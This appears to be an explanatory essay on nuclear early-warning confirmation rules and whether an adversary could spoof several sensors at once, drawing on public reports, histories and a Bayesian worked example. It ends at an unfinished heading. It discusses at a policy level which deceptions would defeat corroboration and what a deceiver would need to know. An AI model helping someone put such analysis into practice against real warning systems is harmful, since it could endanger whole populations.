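# Deceiving several sensors at once: can a nuclear warning system's confirmation rules be faked?

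## How does a warning system confirm that a missile attack is real?

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, ground radars, communication links and command centres that detects ballistic missiles in flight and reports them to a country's leaders. The United States and Russia have run such systems since the Cold War, and China has more recently built radars and satellites for the same purpose. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes the people, sensors, links and procedures that connect a warning to a decision about whether to use nuclear weapons.

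A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). The usual guard against false positives is a corroboration rule, a fixed condition that a report must meet before it counts as confirmed. The best-known example is the American practice of dual phenomenology, which requires that two sensors working on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, both detect the attack.

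American officials have long described the requirement that sensors agree as a cross-check on ambiguous data. The false alarms on the public record came from accidents, such as a failed computer chip or a training tape in the wrong machine, but an adversary who knows the rule could try to satisfy it on purpose. One way would be spoofing, which means giving a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Another would be false data injection, which means altering or inserting measurements after the sensor has made them, either on the way to the processing system or inside it. How much either could achieve depends on where the system checks that sensors agree and what happens once they do.

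### What the sensors detect

The first sign of a ballistic missile launch is the bright infrared glow of the exhaust plume. It lasts only for the first few minutes of flight, while the engines burn, and the missile then coasts to its target. The main American satellites that detect this glow are those of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Six of them are in geostationary orbit, according to Reuters' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), so each stays above the same point on the equator and views the same side of the Earth. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), the directive on the duties of American warning units, also lists the older Defense Support Program satellites and infrared sensors in elongated orbits, which cover smaller regions for part of the time.

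A missile-warning satellite registers a bright infrared source rather than photographing the missile, and the system compares that source with launches that satellites have recorded before. Many other things are bright in the infrared. The American sensors that detect launches also supply civilian agencies with data on wildfires and geologic activity, and sunlight reflected from clouds or the ground can look enough like a missile's plume to raise an alarm.

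Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, used public information to work out how Soviet designers had probably dealt with the sunlight. They believed that the satellites carried filters that passed only narrow bands in which hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, the main products of a missile's combustion, radiate strongly. The cold atmosphere contains the same gases and absorbs sunlight in those bands, so the Earth looks dark and the plume stands out. The satellites also viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile appeared against black space. This angle delayed detection, because the long path through the air hid the missile for roughly the first minute of its flight. Their description of the Russian satellite fleet is long out of date, but a designer can still reduce false positives by accepting slower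 detection.

Radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes from solid objects, so it can detect a missile whether or not its engine is burning. Computers use a series of echoes to track the missile and predict where it will land. Ground radars detect a missile later in its flight, because they cannot see it while it is still below their horizon. Space Operations Command counts seven ground radars in the American force, most of which also track satellites and debris.

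Radars can mistake other objects for missiles. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a rocket body about to fall out of low orbit for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. In January 1995, Russian radars picked up a research rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched from an island off Norway. Forden and colleagues reconstructed the flight and found that, at the radars' resolution, the rocket's speed, altitude and even the way it shed its nose cone resembled those of an American Trident missile. Western analysts think that the infrared satellites did much to calm the alarm, because they were watching the missile fields in the United States and showed no launches there. The satellites could not rule out further missiles from submarines,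 because they did not cover submarine launches well.

The physical case for dual phenomenology, which uses two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, is that the things that fool one sensor mostly don't fool the other. Sunlight on a cloud can fool an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo, and a dead rocket body can fool a radar but has no burning plume for the infrared sensor to detect. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators who investigated a run of false alarms (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), called the arrangement "a fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system and said it had been one for many years.

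Agreement between sensors takes time because they detect an attack at different stages. According to Hart and Goldwater, satellites in 1980 would have reported all the launches in a Soviet attack shortly after they happened. Coastal radars would have detected missiles from submarines within minutes, and the northern radars would have detected intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact, and a missile from a submarine can take much less. Until radar detects the missiles, any report of an attack rests on the satellites' infrared evidence alone.

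A third kind of sensor detects nuclear explosions. The United States has such sensors in space, in a network called the US Nuclear Detonation Detection System, and its Defense Support Program satellites can also detect nuclear radiation. A detonation report can show that someone has used a nuclear weapon, which a plume or radar track cannot do because a missile in flight looks the same with or without a nuclear warhead. But the report arrives only after the first warhead has exploded, so it can confirm an attack only for a government prepared to wait until then. For such a government, it may be the most important confirmation.

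### The path of one report

The inner workings of this system are mostly secret, but one working document is public. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, issued Strategic Instruction 534-16 in September 2011 and released it to the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, in 2018. The released text is heavily redacted in places, and newer instructions may have superseded it. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, allows for both points and argues that the basic design still holds. ("NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation.)

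The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means identifying an event like a launch or detonation against background noise, including aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means analysing characteristics such as the event's location and compass heading to decide whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres, by computer or by voice, with enough detail about who, what, when and where to support a decision.

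According to the instruction, operators can adjust the balance for each of these between doing the job and producing anomalous reports, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Operators are trading false positives against false negatives, and every setting lets some errors through.

When a satellite registers a plume, its data pass through a ground relay station to a mission control station in Colorado, where a crew analyses and validates the event. The report then goes to missile warning centres and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. Radar sites report through separate channels. NORAD's commander assesses whether North America is under attack, and the assessment goes to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Prime Minister of Canada, among others. If another regional command cannot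 assess an attack in its own area, Strategic Command takes over.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), Lt. Col. Richard Cammarota described NORAD's Command Director contacting sensor sites around the world as soon as a launch appeared, while the Pentagon opened a conference with the other command posts. A radar would detect the missile minutes after the satellite did and confirm the attack. Cammarota wrote that no significant action would follow until a source other than the satellites had verified the sighting, except in cases of "early, substantial single-source evidence". He did not explain what would count as substantial. At least as he described it, the two-source rule was a strong default that commanders could set aside.

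The 2011 instruction treats dual phenomenology mainly as a measure of coverage, at least in the passages Hayes quotes. It rates the infrared and radar systems separately by the share of the threatened area each can watch, with green for 75 per cent or more, yellow for 25 to 74.9 per cent, and red for less. Hayes interprets the three steps and the two-sensor requirement as a chain meant to ensure that only corroborated events drive nuclear alerts. The 2022 directive explains more plainly why the second sensor matters. It describes the infrared satellites and ground radars as "separate and distinct systems" that both contribute to attack confirmation, and says satellite reports "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

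Dual phenomenology differs from what the instruction calls stereo coverage, in which two satellites view the same plume from different angles. Stereo coverage shows more accurately where the missile is and where it is heading. But both satellites detect heat, so a false heat source visible to both might deceive both.

Even when sensors use different physics, their reports eventually pass through a common node, which is a computer, link, software component or team that handles reports from all the supposedly independent sensors. NORAD's command centre is one example. Hayes points to others in the satellite ground stations, which serve both the strategic warning network and the one for regional commanders, so a fault or an intrusion there could affect both at once.

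In June 1980, a faulty integrated circuit in NORAD's communications equipment caused false alerts by inserting random numbers of attacking missiles into messages to other command posts. Staff at those posts could see that displays fed directly by the sensors showed nothing, and within minutes they judged the messages to be wrong. This was a version of the raw-data check, which means checking directly with the sensor sites instead of trusting the processed display. Hart and Goldwater record that it was possible because the satellites and coastal radars sent their data to all four main command posts, while every other warning sensor reported only to NORAD.

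### Fast warning and sure warning

The United States holds strategic and theatre warning to different standards. Strategic warning concerns attacks on North America and informs decisions about nuclear forces. The instruction says it leaves little room for error and must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. Theatre warning serves troops and allies within range of shorter-range missiles. These missiles arrive so quickly that regional commanders have adopted a doctrine of "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one, even though this produces more false reports. The name can mislead, because the doctrine assures only that a warning arrives promptly, whether or not it is true.

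Theatre warning relies on lighter checks because soldiers who take shelter after a false alarm lose only a few minutes, whereas the consequences could be far worse if a president believed one. Several of these checks guard against operator mistakes. In peacetime, for instance, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. The site commander may reduce this to a single action in a crisis or a war. After the first voice report, a missile warning centre checks whether the event is real and sends a summary. If the report turns out to be false, the unit that sent it must cancel it.

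It is unclear how well the two standards stay separate. Theatre and strategic warning share satellites and ground stations, and the errors that operators must correct under the instruction include reporting a theatre missile as strategic or the reverse. Hayes worries that an error or a clash in one region could now pass upward within seconds or minutes to a centrally run global system. He is also sceptical of the word "unambiguous", which recurs throughout the document, and thinks that decisions built on the expectation of unambiguous information are "often misleading if not delusional". His criticism of the word seems fair, but the instruction lists false reports, double reports and misclassified missiles as errors to expect, so its drafters evidently did not believe that the system always met the standard.

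### Russia and China

How strict confirmation is matters most for a country that might fire before it has been hit. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has exploded, so that the missiles leave before the enemy can destroy them. An analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2015) lists launch on warning as one of three types of strategic strike that came out of the Cold War, along with the first strike and retaliation, and notes that the decision to launch would rest on information from early-warning systems.

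The Soviet Union seems to have designed its procedures to avoid that dependence. The fullest recent account is *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a working paper by a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. He cautions that almost no documents on accidents exist and that much of the record comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

In his description, a suspected attack produces a graded alarm, such as "a single target" or "a massive launch". Once the General Staff's command centre validates the alarm, the duty officer sets up a conference call that probably includes the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a preliminary command from their portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases". This command removes a physical block that prevents the weapons from carrying out a launch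 order in peacetime, but it does not order a launch. The General Staff then waits for positive confirmation of the attack, which planners expected to come from nuclear detonations on the country's own territory. Even then the leadership could decline to respond, for instance to a single explosion that looked like an accident.

This rule also requires corroboration, but the second phenomenon is an explosion, whereas the Americans look for a radar track. Geography strongly influenced this choice. The Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward, so its radars detected incoming missiles late. Podvig notes that satellites could independently confirm an attack but would not add to the time available for a decision. In the early 1980s the Soviet military began to prepare for launch from under attack, in which missiles leave while enemy warheads are still landing, but the launch order would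 still have waited for the first detonations.

It is unclear whether Russia keeps to this today. In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Read literally, that allows launch on warning. Podvig thinks the wording may serve mainly to make an attacker less certain, and that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same because the reasons for it still hold. This is an inference from geography and past practice that nobody outside the Russian system seems able to check.

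Much less is public about China. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, report that China now has large warning radars and infrared satellites, and that the US Department of Defense believes they are meant to enable a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads explode. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a rule requiring it, but say nobody can judge this with high confidence from open sources. Their evidence is indirect and consists of Chinese writing that emphasizes speed, little public discussion of political safeguards, and technical papers on learned fusion, in which a machine-learning model combines data from several sensors into one assessment. Launch procedures are secret, so the absence of such a rule from published papers is weak evidence that none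 exists.

### What agreement sets in motion

A corroboration rule can play three roles in a warning system. It can show people how much to trust a report. It can start a conference of senior officials or an alert that moves forces to a higher state of readiness. Or it can trigger action with no further human decision. Discussions of nuclear warning often fail to distinguish these roles, although a false confirmation would have very different effects in each.

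The American two-sensor requirement mainly serves the first role. When infrared and radar agree, NORAD is more confident in its assessment, and leaders then decide how to respond. Richter and Tom describe dual phenomenology as a condition that must be met before the United States retaliates, which fits this account if the condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the public accounts, agreement between two sensors does not by itself launch a weapon. After the 1980 alerts, Hart and Goldwater stressed that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to the warning system's reports.

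Conferences and alerts have started on much less evidence. In 1980 there were three levels of conference. Duty officers held missile display conferences to look at unusual data. A threat assessment conference brought in senior figures such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and directed the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President. Hart and Goldwater's figures for January 1979 through June 1980 show that the number of conferences fell steeply from one level to the next.

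| Type of conference | Number held |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

None of the four threat assessment conferences was a response to a real attack. One followed an error in the Mount Hebo radar, so a single type of sensor was enough to start a conference. Another followed a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles, one of which produced an odd prediction of the area at risk. The third followed simulated data in a NORAD computer, and the fourth followed the faulty circuit of June 1980. No sensor had detected anything in either of those two cases.

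The alert measures of 3 June 1980 had the same thin basis. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, ordered its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines. According to a declassified account held by the National Security Archive, which collects US government records, the command took such precautions even on data it knew to be ambiguous, to make sure that the force survived. Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because a threat assessment conference had been convened, not because of sensor data. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

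Strategic Air Command afterwards told its duty officers to compare NORAD's messages with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bomber force. Previously, this check came only before the final judgment. The current thresholds are not public. There is still reason to keep the alert threshold low, because an alert is meant to protect forces during the minutes before anyone can be sure an attack is real.

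Of the known systems, the Soviet Union's Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, comes closest to a rule that acts by itself. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes it as semiautonomous. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored Soviet soil for nuclear explosions using radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

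Podvig describes Perimeter more narrowly, as strictly a communication system built around special missiles that could deliver the launch command directly to individual silos, bypassing the intermediate levels of command. A reserve command post could use it to issue a launch order only if the leadership had already sent the preliminary command, nuclear explosions had been confirmed, and both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post had been lost. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have activated in a period of tension after notifying the adversary. According to documents Podvig cites, the idea lacked sufficient support among the leaders and the system never operated that way. He adds that nobody outside knows how much freedom the reserve post's crew had.

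Podvig's version probably deserves more weight because he works from Soviet documents, while Schwartz and Horowitz mention Perimeter only as background to a survey study of nuclear threats. In both versions, a person still had to act before the missiles were launched. But besides informing that person, the rule changed who was allowed to fire, at a time when no superior could be reached to question the result. Unlike anything in the American scheme, one of its conditions relied on silence as evidence, and silence can result from a failed communications link as well as from the leadership's death.

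## Who would gain from deceiving a warning system, and what would they want it to do?

An adversary could have at least four reasons to deceive a nuclear warning system, and each needs a different deception. The most alarming aim is to provoke a launch by making a country believe that missiles are on their way. An adversary could also want to hide a real attack, discredit the system with repeated false alarms, or draw attention and missile interceptors towards false targets.

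| Aim | What the victim must see | If the victim discovers the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Provoke a launch | A convincing attack that is not happening | The attempt fails, unless the launch order has already gone out |
| Hide a real attack | Nothing, or something harmless | The victim gains back some warning time |
| Discredit the system | Alarms that turn out to be false | Trust may fall further |
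| Draw off attention or interceptors | False targets, before or among the real ones | Interceptors already fired are still gone |

Normally, only a deceiver who wants a launch has to satisfy the whole corroboration rule. Other deceivers can succeed if the sensors disagree, report nothing, or correctly report an attack without identifying which objects matter.

### Hiding, discrediting and distracting

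A government about to attack would want the victim's warning system to stay quiet. Where two kinds of sensor must agree, silencing one until the warheads arrive may be enough to delay confirmation. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) reports on a study group of former officials, military leaders and experts that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, convened. In one of its scenarios, false missiles fill NORAD's screens, but a footnote adds that a state would more likely disrupt the warning system to mask a real attack.

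There is also a near-precedent for hiding an attack. In 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria. Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, relays reports that the Israelis used a computer program called Suter to enter the Syrian air-defence network, see what its radars detected and manipulate them so that the aircraft went unnoticed. How the program worked remains unclear. Futter also cites reports that American officials considered a cyberattack on Libya's air-defence radars in 2011. Both cases concerned air defences and conventional raids, so they don't show that anyone could hide an attack from a nuclear warning network, but they do suggest that a capable state would want its enemy's sensors to miss an attack it was about to launch.

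Discrediting a system probably takes less effort, because the false alarms can be partial and brief, and can still work if the victim eventually recognizes them as false. Futter quotes the cybersecurity writers Singer and Friedman, who thought that only a small percentage of attacks would have to succeed before people doubted any information from a computer. An attacker might even want the victim to suspect its own equipment. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, relied partly on this. One of its architects said the plan was for the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. A bluff might also work. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that a false but credible claim to have planted malicious code in nuclear weapons could undermine confidence in them as much as real code would.

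It is harder to predict what people would do once they had lost trust in the system. Operators who had sat through a run of false alarms might dismiss a real one, which would suit an adversary planning an attack. Leaders might instead feel pressure to fire while they still could. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that a government that discovered its systems were compromised might also back down, because it would have learned that its position was weaker than it had thought. An adversary could therefore start such a campaign fairly easily but would have little control over the result.

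For the fourth aim, Aerospace Corporation's *Spoofing* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of threats to space systems, describes decoys that imitate ballistic missiles. The attacker uses them to preoccupy the defender before a real strike or to reduce the number of interceptors left to meet it. A corroboration rule gives limited protection because it can help establish that an attack is under way, but the defender must also work out which objects are dangerous. The entry describes what an attacker could do and is not evidence that anyone has done it.

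### Why provoke a launch?

A launch would be the worst result of a false confirmation, but most states seem to have little reason to want one. If a nuclear-armed state tricked its rival into seeing incoming missiles, the rival would probably fire at that state. The deceiver would then face the retaliation its own weapons exist to deter, without having first destroyed any of the rival's missiles. Even a leader who had decided to fight a nuclear war would seem to do better by launching a real attack and hiding it.

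The deception would also last no more than about half an hour, because the victim would learn the truth when no missiles landed. It would be shorter still if the missiles seemed to come from a nearby submarine. To succeed, it would have to make the victim order a launch before then. If a country waits for nuclear explosions on its own soil before launching, as Podvig thinks Russia probably still does, false missiles could at most prompt the preliminary command.

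The motive makes more sense for a third party that wants two other countries to fight. Strategists call this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst that sets off a reaction and comes out unchanged. In an early definition, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1960) described it as the notion that a third party or country might deliberately start a war between the two major powers for its own reasons. In the usual version, a country ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world would try to move up two places by getting the top two to destroy each other.

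Kahn doubted this for two reasons. He found it difficult to believe any power would go through with it, because the risks to the instigator were so great. More important, he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt slow-reacting systems "with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war. He still thought a third party with enough capability might manage it if it tried hard enough.

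Kahn considered another version much more likely, in which a desperate country has a problem that only a wider war can solve. His example was an India that was losing a war to China and wanted the United States to strike China and Russia. His first objection is weaker here, because a country already facing disaster may accept a risk that would deter an ambitious one. It only has to expect that the wider war will leave it better off than it would otherwise be.

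Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, considered the same danger from the victim's side. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." A false alarm or a third party's mischief can trigger a decision, but he found it hard to imagine this leading to full-scale war unless leaders saw a great advantage in striking first. Each side would then worry that the other felt the same urgency. If a country's weapons can survive a surprise attack, its leaders can wait for better evidence, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to rush. By this argument, even a good deception's chance of starting a war depends heavily on how vulnerable the victim's forces are.

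Kahn's prediction about slow-reacting systems only partly came true. The conferences that NORAD and the Pentagon hold before any decision are the kind of pause he had in mind. But in 2018 Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote that nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons were ready to launch within minutes, and that a first strike could destroy land-based missiles. In their scenario, the president knows that the warning may be false but doesn't have time to find out. A deceiver could therefore succeed without removing all of the president's doubt.

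### Catalytic war in current writing

Academic work on the idea soon followed, including Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962). James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, has since revived the idea and applied it to AI in a Modern War Institute article, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. In Johnson's account, the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon. It could use cyberattacks and false information, and it could deceive both sides at once, so that each blamed the other.

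Johnson illustrates this with fictional scenarios, most of which bypass the warning sensors. In one, a third party floods social media with fake satellite images of mobile missile launchers on the move. In another, hired hackers leak a fake video of generals plotting an attack into a rival's AI-assisted intelligence system. Johnson mentions spoofing only in a list of methods a third party might use. A corroboration rule for missile launches would not catch the fake images or video, because neither imitates a sensor report. Either could still make leaders more willing to believe a later false warning.

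Real incidents of this sort have had much milder results. In 2016, a news site falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by warning Israel that his country had them too. In 2014, Futter notes, someone hacked an Israeli military Twitter account and announced that rockets had hit the nuclear facility at Dimona. People evidently spread false nuclear alarms, and a senior official can believe one, but neither incident tested a system in which sensors have to agree.

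Futter also describes an Israeli war game from 2013 in which a regional conflict involving cyberattacks brought the United States and Russia to the brink of war. This gives some support to Kahn's view that a smaller war could draw in larger powers, although players in a game don't face the consequences of their decisions.

### Who has both the motive and the means?

Most actors who might want a catalytic war are not the ones best able to start it. Lindsay thinks non-state actors are unlikely to have much capability against NC3. He considers other nuclear powers the most likely intruders, because the work demands a mature intelligence service and an intruder would want its own forces to fall back on if the operation failed. But nuclear powers also have the most to fear from provoking a launch against themselves.

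Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, however, thought that a false attack would "most plausibly" come from a non-state or third-party actor. They did not explain why, but they may have been thinking mainly about who would want a false attack, whereas Lindsay was asking who could carry one out. Few candidates fit both judgments. The best fit is probably a highly capable state that is outside the main rivalry or losing a smaller war, and that expects to escape both the blame and the worst of the fighting.

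Lindsay and Johnson disagree about how easily the culprit could escape blame. Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, stresses that cyberattacks are hard to trace and expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst about their rival and investigate less carefully. Lindsay doubts that tracing would be so difficult, because few actors could carry out such an intrusion and the stakes would be high. His argument is convincing for an investigation that lasts weeks, but Johnson's concern seems more relevant to a president who has only minutes to respond to a false warning. Still, a third party would have to consider that survivors might identify it later.

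AI could enable more actors to deceive a warning system. Johnson accepts that attacking warning satellites and radars would probably be beyond less sophisticated non-state groups, but expects AI to lower the barrier. In a review of his book on AI and deterrence, the Arms Control Association also credits him with extending the idea of catalytic war to states without nuclear weapons. Lindsay's 2019 assessment may be most outdated on technical expertise, which better AI tools could most readily supply. It is less clear that they could supply secret knowledge of how a particular command works.

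### Evidence, judgment and open questions

Published statements about spoofed warnings can sound more certain than the evidence for them justifies. In a 2015 report quoted by Futter, the Global Zero Commission on Nuclear Risk Reduction asked whether unauthorised actors could "spoof early warning networks into reporting attack indications that precipitate overreactions". This was one of several questions the commission raised in that passage without answering it there.

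Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer answered "Absolutely" to the question of whether false indications of an attack could happen, and they cited two accidents. One was the faulty chip of 1980. The other was a Soviet alarm in 1983, when the warning system registered sunlight on clouds as five missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Dumbacher (2025), writing about deepfakes and nuclear war, begins with the 1983 alarm.

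The two accidents are good evidence that false warnings can reach the people who must act on them, but weaker evidence that an adversary could produce one deliberately. Neither accident met the two-sensor requirement, because the sunlight fooled only satellites and the chip fooled no sensor. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledged that, as of 2018, nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. This is not very reassuring because, as Futter observes, national security organisations are extremely reluctant to reveal when attackers have compromised them.

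Futter himself was more cautious, and in 2016 he considered the direct threat of cyber sabotage to nuclear forces limited, at least for the time being. But he named early warning as an obvious target in a crisis and worried that third parties might disguise their attacks as someone else's.

Lindsay examined how deception could lead to war in more detail than the others. He listed 21 ways in which cyber operations could raise the risk of nuclear escalation, including a false-flag operation in which a third party persuades one nuclear power that another is about to attack. The third party would have to expect to benefit from a nuclear war, he wrote, and that expectation may not be rational. Leaders would also need some further reason to act on a false warning before checking it. He considered all 21 scenarios very unlikely, but thought them worth attention because a nuclear war would be so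 destructive.

Lindsay counts hundreds, if not thousands, of false alarms that did not lead to a decision to launch. He asks whether this reflects luck or reliable organisations, and leaves the question open. The record may not predict how warning systems would respond to deliberate deception, because accidents happen at arbitrary times, while a deceiver could wait for a crisis.

### What the deceiver would have to know

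An adversary trying to provoke a launch would need to know the corroboration rule, its thresholds, and how the people behind it are likely to respond. According to Lindsay, any serious operation against NC3 would require long reconnaissance, expertise in the particular systems, rehearsal, and study of the target organisation's routines and human behaviour. The intruder would also need a way to monitor progress and notice signs of discovery. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and it attacked only nuclear fuel production, which Lindsay expects to be an easier target than the command system of a working arsenal.

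The outline of the American rule has been public for decades, but its thresholds are mostly secret. Outsiders know even less about the Russian and Chinese rules. Foreign intelligence services may know much more, but the public has no way to tell how much.

The other aims require less of this knowledge. Someone who wants to discredit the system needs to cause alarms that people will notice, and someone hiding an attack needs to know which sensors would detect it. Neither has to predict whether a president will order a nuclear strike. Such a prediction would be difficult even with full access to the records that Hart and Goldwater examined, because those records include no missile attack conference.

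## Why does agreement between sensors persuade, and when should it not?

Agreement between two sensors is good evidence of an attack because unrelated faults rarely make both wrong at the same moment. The second sensor adds much less if someone may be deceiving both, because the two false reports would then have the same cause.

### When error rates can be multiplied

Suppose that each of two sensors wrongly reports an attack on one day in 1,000. The chance that both do so on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, but only if the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one sensor makes an error in the other no more likely.

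The chance that both sensors err on the same day is the chance that the first errs multiplied by the chance that the second errs when the first does. Suppose each sensor errs on one day in 1,000, and a shared cause, such as a faulty computer handling both reports, makes the second err on half the days when the first does. Both then err together on one day in 2,000, which is 500 times as often as if their errors were independent, although each sensor's own error rate is the same in both cases.

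A deceiver who knows the corroboration rule is an extreme case of a shared cause, because they will set out to fool both sensors. When the deception works, a false report from the first sensor is almost certain to be followed by one from the second. Two sensors that rely on different physics are harder to fool, because the deceiver has to prepare a separate false signal for each, but their errors are still not independent.

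In *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, Turner (1969), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, calculated how much dependent errors can increase the number of false warnings. He modelled a hypothetical automatic system that issues a warning when it counts 11 apparent launches in five minutes. With about 20 independent false detections an hour, the system gives two false warnings a year. When Turner kept the hourly total the same but had the false detections arrive in pairs, the number rose to 149 a year. When they arrived in threes, it passed 1,000. He suggested that such clusters could form if one natural event registered in several sensors and the software counted it several times.

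The American instruction on missile warning that Hayes analysed deals with a similar problem, in which one report can arrive twice and look like corroboration. The system sends reports over a fast link and also over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, so a processor has to delete the second copy before anyone treats it as a new event. The instruction also lists "double release", in which a single missile is reported under two track numbers, as an error that operators must correct.

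### What agreement is worth

False agreement can be very rare and still be more common than a real attack. To judge what agreement means, a leader also has to consider how likely an attack was in the first place. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how to combine the two:

P(attack | agreement) = P(agreement | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(agreement)

P means "the probability of" and the bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that an attack is happening, given that the sensors agree. On the right, P(agreement) is the probability that the sensors agree for any reason, including a real attack, an accident or deception.

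The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that on a given day the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000,000, and the chance that two sensors agree by accident is 1 in 10,000,000. Each sensor detects a real attack 95 per cent of the time, so both detect it about 90 per cent of the time if their misses are independent. Over 10 million such days, there would be about ten attacks, and both sensors would detect about nine of them. They would also agree by accident about once. So when the sensors agree, the chance of a real attack is about 90 per cent.

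If there is also a 1 in 2,000,000 chance each day that somebody deceives both sensors, this adds five false agreements over the same 10 million days. Nine of the 15 agreements are then real, so the chance of an attack when the sensors agree falls to 60 per cent, even though the sensors work as well as before.

Suppose the government adds a third sensor, which also detects 95 per cent of attacks, and requires all three to agree, so that accidental agreement becomes a hundred times rarer. Without a deceiver, the chance of attack when all three agree is now 99.9 per cent. If a deceiver controls all three sensors, the five successful deceptions remain, and the chance is only 63 per cent. If the deceiver cannot control the third sensor, a deception succeeds only when that sensor happens to give a false alarm at the same time, which it does about one time in a hundred, and the chance of attack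 is about 99 per cent.

| Sensors that agree | Possible deception | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 90% |
| Two | Reaches both | 60% |
| Three | None | 99.9% |
| Three | Reaches all three | 63% |
| Three | Reaches only two | About 99% |

Adding sensors can nearly eliminate accidental agreement while doing little to prevent deception. If the deceiver controls every sensor, removing all accidental agreement would still leave the chance of attack at about 63 per cent. A fourth sensor under the deceiver's control would lower it to 62 per cent, because it would miss some real attacks without exposing any faked ones.

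The result depends heavily on how likely deception is compared with attack. In the example, successful deception is half as likely as an attack. That may be far too high, since few actors seem to have both a motive to provoke a launch and the means to do it. If deception were only a hundredth as likely as an attack, agreement between two sensors would still mean an 89 per cent chance of attack, and leaders could largely ignore the possibility of deception.

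Suppose that a crisis makes both attack and deception a hundred times as likely, while accidents stay as rare as before. A leader who considers only accidents would calculate a 99.9 per cent chance of attack when two sensors agree. Including deception lowers that chance to 64 per cent. A good record of avoiding accidental errors is therefore least helpful when a deceiver is most likely to act.

### Jones's Lemma

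Students of military deception came to a similar conclusion from history. In the late 1970s the CIA hired consultants to examine deception methods, and a 1980 study from this work identified ten maxims. One is Jones's Lemma, named after R. V. Jones, a British physicist who worked in scientific intelligence during the Second World War. It holds that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but that the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the deception. Jones developed the idea from his experience with practical jokes, especially telephone hoaxes, in which the victim can judge only by a voice.

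The first half of the lemma fits the case in which the deceiver cannot control a third sensor, and that sensor exposes nearly every attempt. The second half describes what a target will believe, which may differ from what the evidence justifies. When the deceiver controls three sensors, a target who never considers deception will be 99.9 per cent sure of an attack, although the evidence justifies only 63 per cent. The number of sensors that agree is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack is real unless at least one of them is beyond the deceiver's control, and the people receiving the reports may have no way to know whether that is the case.

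The content of the reports provides further evidence. Turner considered matching the descriptions in two warnings a very powerful safeguard, for example by using one system's data on a missile's early flight to predict what another should detect later. Two unrelated faults are unlikely to produce descriptions of the same missile. A deceiver can try to make the descriptions match, but would have to know a good deal about how each system would report a real attack. Under strict matching, however, small measurement errors will sometimes make two accurate reports of one missile look inconsistent.

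### How often do real systems give false alarms?

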